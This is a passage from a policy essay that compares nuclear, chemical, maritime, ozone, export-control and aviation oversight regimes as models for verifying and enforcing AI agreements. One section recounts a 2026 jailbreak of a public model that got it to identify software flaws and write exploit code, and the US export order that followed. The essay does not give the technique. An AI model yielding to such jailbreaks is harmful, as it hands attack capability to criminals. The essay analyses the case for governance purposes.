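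The United States may be about to accept the older arrangement in a new nuclear country. Its planned agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require the Additional Protocol or bar the country from enriching uranium (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the provisions "very satisfactory". That may be fair for the declared plants, but Iraq's declared plants were also in good order while it worked secretly on nuclear weapons.

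### Who pays the inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states refused even an increase for inflation, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing.

Many member states also pay late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed. In June 2026 the IAEA had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The agency was still operating in November.

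The chemical weapons inspectors are also short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that they are missing a quarter of their €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Both agencies depend on dues from the governments they inspect, so a large member can weaken inspection by not paying, without breaking any rule about access.

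### Inspecting private chemical companies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites, because many chemicals that can make a weapon also have everyday uses. Companies make plastics with phosgene, for example, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

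The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and how much industry uses them. Sarin and other nerve agents are in Schedule 1, and phosgene is in Schedule 3. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report this to the national authority, a government office that each member has to set up. The authority combines the reports from the country's companies into an annual declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW can inspect plants that make more than about 200 tonnes a year, as well as many factories that make other organic chemicals, since some could switch to making weapons.

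Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. It gives a phosgene plant five days' notice, and the visit normally takes no more than a day. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Officials from the national authority accompany them and settle disputes with the company about access. If the company has broken the law, its own government has to prosecute, and the convention obliges every member to make the banned activities a crime.

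Companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes. The convention therefore allows "managed access", which lets a company cover equipment or withhold a document if it can show in some other way that it complies. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can set the instrument to compare it only with a library of relevant chemicals, so they learn whether any of those are present but nothing about the rest of the mixture. Governments and chemical companies tested inspection methods in trial visits before the treaty was signed, which probably helped to win the industry's support.

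Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, though it can use managed access to protect secrets. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Formally, this is a stronger power than the IAEA has ever had.

No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that does so may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, it will have embarrassed itself and cleared the government it accused. It may also face a demand for an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but it is difficult to know how many.

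Inspectors have a clearer record with chemical weapons that governments declared. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes to the OPCW and destroyed all of it under the agency's supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Syria showed the limits of relying on declarations. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces went on using chemical weapons.

At first the OPCW could establish only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon. In June 2018 its members voted to let it identify the attacker as well. Its investigators have since attributed one attack to the Islamic State group and several to the Syrian air force, including the one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. They cannot punish anyone, but their findings give governments and prosecutors a much better basis for punishment than competing accusations do. There are no comparable inspectors for biological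 weapons, because talks on a protocol to establish an inspectorate failed in 2001.

### What AI inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to computing. Developers and cloud companies would declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules. They would also check for undeclared large clusters and for undeclared large jobs on known clusters, the task at which nuclear safeguards failed in Iraq.

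Suppose an agreement requires developers to test each frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to identify the model the developer trained, run the test on it and confirm that customers were using that same model. They would also need to know that the developer had submitted every large model it had, which they could not establish by testing the public product alone.

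Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually answer all these questions. They consider only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The last column gives the status in mid-2025.

| Layer | What it could show | What it could miss | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Activity on chips with weak or missing security features | Early versions from several chipmakers, probably not secure enough |
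| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data moving between chips fits the declared work | Activity that does not cross the tapped connections | Designs, the strongest of which need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters, plus repeats of sampled work | Whether the chips' total activity fits the declared work | Activity smaller than the measurement error | Simple sensors, with unsolved problems in the analysis |
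| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about and report | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Working models in other fields |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | False accounts that sound convincing | Long practice in other kinds of inspection |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Whatever the agencies fail to find, or won't share | Working agencies, mostly in powerful countries |

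Chips with good security features would give inspectors the most exact evidence, because they could sign a record of each job as they ran it. AI chips already have some of these features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

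Separate devices avoid some of this trouble, since both sides could examine a simple sensor much more thoroughly than an AI chip. They would need to do so, because a foreign device in a data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. A sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. Inspectors could use fewer, perhaps one for each rack of servers, if they accepted less accurate measurements.

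Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. Training a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI lists 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta lists 529 for Llama 3 and Google lists 1,254 for Gemini. A secret is hard to keep among so many people, although a government could choose a small and loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Intelligence agencies already gather evidence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other governments may not believe evidence they can't examine, especially if it comes from a rival of the accused country.

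Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually become confident in verification, with each layer compensating for failures in the others. They base this on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tested such a system against a government determined to defeat it. They expect that a violator could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. So for the next few years, an AI agreement would probably have to rely mainly on people and intelligence, which provide weaker evidence than the IAEA gets from a sealed container.

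The checks on computing would also have done little about the Hugging Face breach. They are meant to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and OpenAI could have passed them despite its main failure, which was to isolate its agents badly during tests. Staff could have reported that failure, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are well suited to security practices that plainly affect employees' daily work.

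### Counting chips and counting plutonium

AI chips are in some ways easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to the inside of pipes. They are separate objects that could carry unique numbers, as fuel assemblies do, and an inspector could follow a random sample from the factory to the scrapyard. Counting electricity or algorithms would work less well, because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space.

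Inspectors can infer much less about an owner's intentions from chips than from plutonium. A country has few innocent reasons to separate plutonium in secret, but the same chips can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. Inspectors would therefore have to track how computing time is used as well as where the chips are.

An imaginary data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 900,000 chip-days of work in 90 days. Its operator declares jobs that add up to 870,000. The missing 30,000 chip-days are the work of about 330 chips for the 90 days. If the inspectors' estimate has an error of 5%, or 45,000 chip-days, they can't tell whether anything is wrong, but the gap is too small for a large training run. At a centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error would be 450,000 chip-days, the work of 5,000 chips for 90 days, which is large-scale computing by the definition above. As at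 the big plutonium plant, the inspectors would need a more exact measurement or a second kind of evidence.

The IAEA can also specify eight kilograms as the amount of plutonium that matters. The figure is rough, but it has a basis in physics and hasn't changed for decades. Nobody can give an equivalent number of chip-days for AI, because the danger depends on the algorithms, the data and how people use the model. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could verifiably stay below a limit on computing or test scores and still be unsafe. An agreement would need a way to revise its limits often, and inspectors would have to check the tests as well as the results.

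### Cheaper training, copied models and scattered chips

Any fixed limit on computing would catch less each year. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 9,000 chips today would need 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Better chips would reduce the number further. Baker and colleagues accept that inspection probably can't prevent anyone from reaching a particular level of ability forever. They want it to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and have time to prepare defences before the abilities behind them spread. This is a much more modest aim than the IAEA's, which is to keep plutonium out of weapons indefinitely.

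Model weights are harder to account for than plutonium because they can be copied. Careful accounts may show that plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Secure chips or network taps might one day confirm that a model runs only on approved hardware, but power meters would be unlikely to reveal a small copy in use, and few people need to know about it. Once a developer has published the weights, inspectors cannot account for the copies at all, so they would have to do their most important work before release, during training and testing.

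This makes access to companies' secrets unavoidable, but the chemical inspectors' method could help protect them. A secure computer could hold both the model and the inspectors' test, and report only whether the model passed. This would keep the weights secret from the inspectors and the questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train its model to pass. Two governments that distrust each other could staff inspections as Argentina and Brazil do, with Americans checking Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors checking American ones. But Argentina and Brazil had far less at stake commercially and had already decided to end their rivalry.

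Another lesson from chemical weapons is that inspectors need milder options than a challenge inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to doubtful evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and in serious cases asking for a temporary pause at the data centre. Governments are more likely to ask a question than to make a public accusation. The national authority could help show who was at fault. It should normally notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so if it reports a company promptly, the government is less likely to have been involved.

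Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, which makes it harder to detect through satellite images or visits to suspicious buildings. Staff would still know about the project, and records tracking each chip from the factory would still show its owner. It is easiest to start these records with new chips, because inspectors would have to trace chips already sold through their past owners. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, and sold many more afterwards. The number to trace grows by millions each year without a register.

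## Trade bans, port detention and export controls

A register of AI chips would be easiest to start at factories and borders, where governments already stop goods. A government can enforce a standard on a foreign company by controlling what enters and leaves its territory. It doesn't need to send inspectors abroad, and it often doesn't need the consent of the company's government. Governments have used this power for decades against unsafe ships and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States has used it on AI chips since 2022 and, for 18 days in June 2026, on two AI models.

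### Holding unsafe ships in port

Under international law, the country where a ship is registered, known as its "flag state", is mainly responsible for its safety. Owners can choose where to register, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, though few of the owners live there. Registries earn fees from each ship, and an owner who dislikes strict inspections can move to another registry, so flag states have a commercial reason to be lenient. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil on a coast whose government, France, had no part in supervising the ship.

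In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, a practice known as port state control. They check ships against existing international conventions and make no new rules. They also apply the conventions to ships registered in countries that never ratified them, so a country can't exempt its ships from them by not ratifying. The power to detain a ship comes from the port country's national law.

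All the authorities use one database, so an inspector in Rotterdam can see what a Spanish inspector found last month. The database scores each ship's risk based on its age, type, past defects, and the records of its flag state and operating company. Authorities inspect high-risk ships about every six months, ordinary ones about once a year, and low-risk ones every two to three years.

If inspectors find a serious danger, such as lifeboats that won't launch, they detain the ship until the crew or a shipyard fixes it. The owner of a ship that earns $20,000 a day would lose $200,000 in ten days, plus repairs and port fees. The authorities also rate flag states on white, grey and black lists, based on three years of detentions. After repeated detentions, a ship with a poorly rated flag loses access to every port in the region for at least three months, and eventually for good. A bad rating also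 brings more inspections for every ship with that flag, so owners have a reason to leave lax registries.

Inspectors working under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding detained ships in about 4% of inspections in 2024, up slightly from 2023 but down from more than 9% in 2000. The fall probably reflects safer ships, but the rate also depends on which ships inspectors choose. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's ports, but they do little about ships that avoid strict ports. Old tankers carrying Russian oil, some with false registrations, pass European coasts without stopping at ports there, and the law of the sea limits what coastal states can do to a passing ship.

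### The ban, the fund and the vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the same limits. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank, and every country in the UN is now a member.

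Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. They decided this was impractical because customs officers would have had nothing to detect. Officers would have the same problem with a car designed using an uncertified AI model.

A trade ban alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage. They got an extra ten years to meet the main limits, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich members have since contributed more than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries have the same number of seats on the committee that spends the money.

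When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the members of the Montreal Protocol restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international donors paid to close its factories. Production stopped about five years later. Either measure alone might have failed, since Russia was short of money and its factories could earn more by exporting.

The protocol also lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both rich and poorer countries. The new limit binds all members, including those who voted against it. In practice, members have reached agreement without voting. They first agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, then to end it by 2000, and then moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement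 could likewise let members change a testing threshold by a quick vote but require ratification for a new kind of duty.

In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, were about 25% higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. The protocol required all countries to stop making it by 2010. Other researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11.

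Chinese authorities inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks of CFC-11 and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions of the gas had fallen back to about their earlier level. The other members of the Montreal Protocol never penalised China. But the evidence came from the air over other countries, so China could not keep it secret, although researchers still could not say where much of the increase had come from. Secretly training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air.

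### Who stops a smuggled chip?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the range of chips covered several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues licences. The exporter must work out whether its chip needs a licence and whether the buyer is who it seems to be. Customs officers can stop a shipment, and the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers. The rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because their designers or manufacturers use American technology.

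Once the chips are abroad, American officials usually need another government's permission to check them. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking machines, which slows China's efforts to make its own chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia, another suspected smuggling route, began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips that year. These governments have reasons to help, such as keeping their companies' access to American chips, but they also profit from trade with China.

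There is now little doubt that chips are being smuggled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

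The number of chips smuggled is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which would be enough for several large training runs.

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers, which may then pass through several more owners. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described new monitoring technology and a new chief compliance officer, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. This assurance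 does not cover customers that Nvidia should have suspected but didn't. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after press reports of possible diversion.

Government enforcement also has gaps. BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026), but by July it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

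A Chinese company can also rent computing time in another country without importing a chip. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to this kind of remote access. In June, before the bill had become law, the Commerce Department acted as if it already had similar power over AI models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

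On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

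Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately and privately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick named China and Russia as concerns, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military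 intelligence* (2026). But the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadian law firms.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on thousands of Fable's answers. But the department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code behind them.

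In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would more easily support restricting dangerous answers than banning all foreign use, which would make sense only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. The department could therefore issue a similar order on the same uncertain basis.

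The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to have access to Mythos, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available to the public again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

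Other governments had no formal part in these decisions. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but the order required an American licence for that access. At a G7 summit, President Macron of France explored access through trusted partners, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune (2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians from several parties called for Europe to have its own AI.

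### Was speed worth it?

A hacker can use a jailbreak within hours, but a new regulation usually takes months to write. If Fable gave the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners, even a few days' delay could have let attackers into systems that would take far longer to repair. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked those abilities, and that Anthropic did not take requests for a fix seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked for Fable to be taken down within 90 minutes.

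In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. But the danger may have been much smaller than officials feared. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government's public case included no technical evidence against it.

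Uncertain evidence can justify a short pause while experts check a serious claim. Eighteen days under an order aimed at the wrong group are harder to justify, since a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. CEPA notes that the shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer networks.

The lack of an interagency review added to the suspicion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order had not gone through one and did not need to, S&P Global reports. He denied that the order was based on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its AI. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each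 party, asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other models, and what would get the order lifted.

The order also put pressure on developers to join the government's voluntary testing scheme. Ten days earlier, President Trump had invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Export controls can therefore enforce an officially voluntary standard, but developers then have to guess what it requires.

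### Rasser's review agency

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an independent agency, built on CAISI, to review the security of frontier models. Each model would get a 30-day review before release, with outside evaluators checking the results. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish its reasons within 30 days or the order would lapse, and the company could go to court. Rasser matches the response to the finding:

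| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and better records |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

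If Anthropic's account is right, Fable belonged in the first row, and the agency could have found this out over a weekend. Rasser answers the objection that 72 hours is too short by pointing out that the agency would check one specific claim about a model it had already tested. That seems reasonable for a jailbreak that someone can demonstrate, but a claim about what a model might do in unusual conditions could take weeks to test.

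A bigger doubt is whether such an agency could stay independent. Companies could win over its staff, or a president could use it against a developer they disliked. Rasser wants fixed terms for its leaders, several competing outside evaluators and public funding instead of industry fees, and argues that private calls to cabinet secretaries are a worse form of influence. The agency would also need many more people. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year.

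Rasser also wants allies to recognize each other's security evaluations, then adopt common tests, and much later coordinate export controls. Allies would learn more about the American models they depend on, but would still rely on an agency that answers to the US government. They would probably want to include their own experts in the reviews and to be notified before an order cut off their hospitals or banks.

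### When a border gives leverage

Border controls work best when officials can recognise what they are looking for and someone is able to stop it. Officials can easily find a ship in a harbour, but they may miss a chip inside a server because it is easy to mislabel. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is even easier to stop, because the developer can switch it off within hours, but the developer can't do this once the weights are public.

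These measures also work only if the company or country under pressure lacks a good alternative. Neighbouring ports share their records partly so that a detained ship's owner can't use the next harbour instead. Restrictions on AI models are less effective because Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable did, according to the German Marshall Fund. If the United States uses these restrictions carelessly, it weakens them, because each sudden shutdown gives foreign customers another reason to choose a supplier outside US control.

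Pressure improves safety only if it also comes with a demand that the other side can meet. A shipowner gets a list of defects, and the ship can sail once they are fixed. Anthropic at first got neither a list nor a test to pass, and had to negotiate both while its customers waited.

The countries needed to make a control work must have a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's fund gave poorer members one. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to the supply chain for AI chips, so they could weaken American controls by declining to match them. The German Marshall Fund considers existing export-control groups too slow, because they have many members and decide by consensus. It suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments could settle disputes over access before one of them orders a shutdown.

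## Private auditors, standards bodies and industry commitments

CAISI, the US testing body, is so small that officials often have to rely on what a developer tells them about its model. Regulators of older technologies have had the same problem and handed much of the work to private organisations. Standards committees write the technical requirements behind a law, and private assessors check whether products meet them. In American aviation, some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of its designs on the regulator's behalf. The regulator usually keeps the power to penalise, but it may have little evidence of its own.

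### From a committee draft to a CE mark

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. The Act doesn't explain in detail what good procedures look like. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards that do.

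The joint committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC drafted a standard for quality management, prEN 18286. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, collect comments on such drafts and vote on them. After CEN and CENELEC publish the final version, the Commission checks it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities have to assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

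A company that wants to sell software that identifies people by their faces in the EU can carry out the conformity assessment itself if it has fully applied the listed standards. Otherwise it must hire a "notified body", an assessor that is usually a private company. A national authority appoints these assessors, often after an accreditation body has checked their competence and independence. The assessor examines the company's procedures and technical documents and issues a certificate. The company can then put a CE mark on its software and sell it throughout the EU. The assessor audits the company regularly and can withdraw the certificate, but only a public authority can fine the company.

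Makers of hiring and credit-scoring software assess themselves whether or not they use the standards, so outsiders would normally check such software only after it went on sale.

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but public comment on the first of them, a draft on quality management, did not open until that October. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

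International standards are further along, but certification to them shows less. ISO and IEC, the main global standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, and companies can already hire an auditor to certify that they meet it. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing the risks of AI, not that any particular model is safe. It also doesn't create a legal presumption that the company's AI systems meet the requirements of the EU AI Act.

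For general-purpose AI models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories agree to bring in outside evaluators for their riskier models unless they search and find nobody qualified.

Companies also strongly influence the standards, because they can afford to pay experts to sit on committees for years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Some of that is unavoidable, since few other people know how to test these systems.

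### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Each plan set out how Boeing would show that part of the aircraft met the rules.

One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA staff did not learn how powerful it had become. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

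In 2016, Boeing conducted an internal survey of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Congressional investigators later published the survey.

The mistake spread abroad through mutual recognition. European and other regulators accepted most of the FAA's work and looked closely only at selected features, so they were partly relying on Boeing's employees too. After the second crash, they stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The EU's aviation agency then did its own review and let the MAX fly again two months after the FAA did.

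In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems, and banned managers from interfering with those employees. Such interference seems to have continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pushed a colleague who acted for the FAA to sign off on a 737 MAX that the colleague had found noncompliant. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

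Regulators will probably have to delegate some work to AI developers too, because a developer's staff know the most about its model. But a regulator needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a small change has become dangerous. Rasser's proposal that allies recognise each other's security evaluations would carry the same risk as mutual recognition in aviation, unless each ally repeated at least a few of the tests.

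### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies feared that another accident would close all their plants, and by the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch and interview operators, then rate the plant from 1 to 5.

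INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, who can put pressure on a company with poor ratings. The industry's insurer also considers them when setting premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best once the NRC had shown that it would act.

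American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and they had fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but NRC rules also became stricter and owners had more to gain from keeping their plants running. Peer review can miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

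The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to create the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It covers nearly every commercial nuclear plant. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, but before the tsunami of 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design. WANO has since added emergency planning and some aspects of design to its reviews, and it now aims to review each plant at least every four years. Its reports are still confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it does.

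AI developers might also agree to inspect each other if they expected one company's accident to bring restrictions on all of them. But they have more to lose from letting competitors in than nuclear companies did. Most American nuclear companies were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show their methods to engineers from other states without losing customers.

### DNA orders that nobody has to screen

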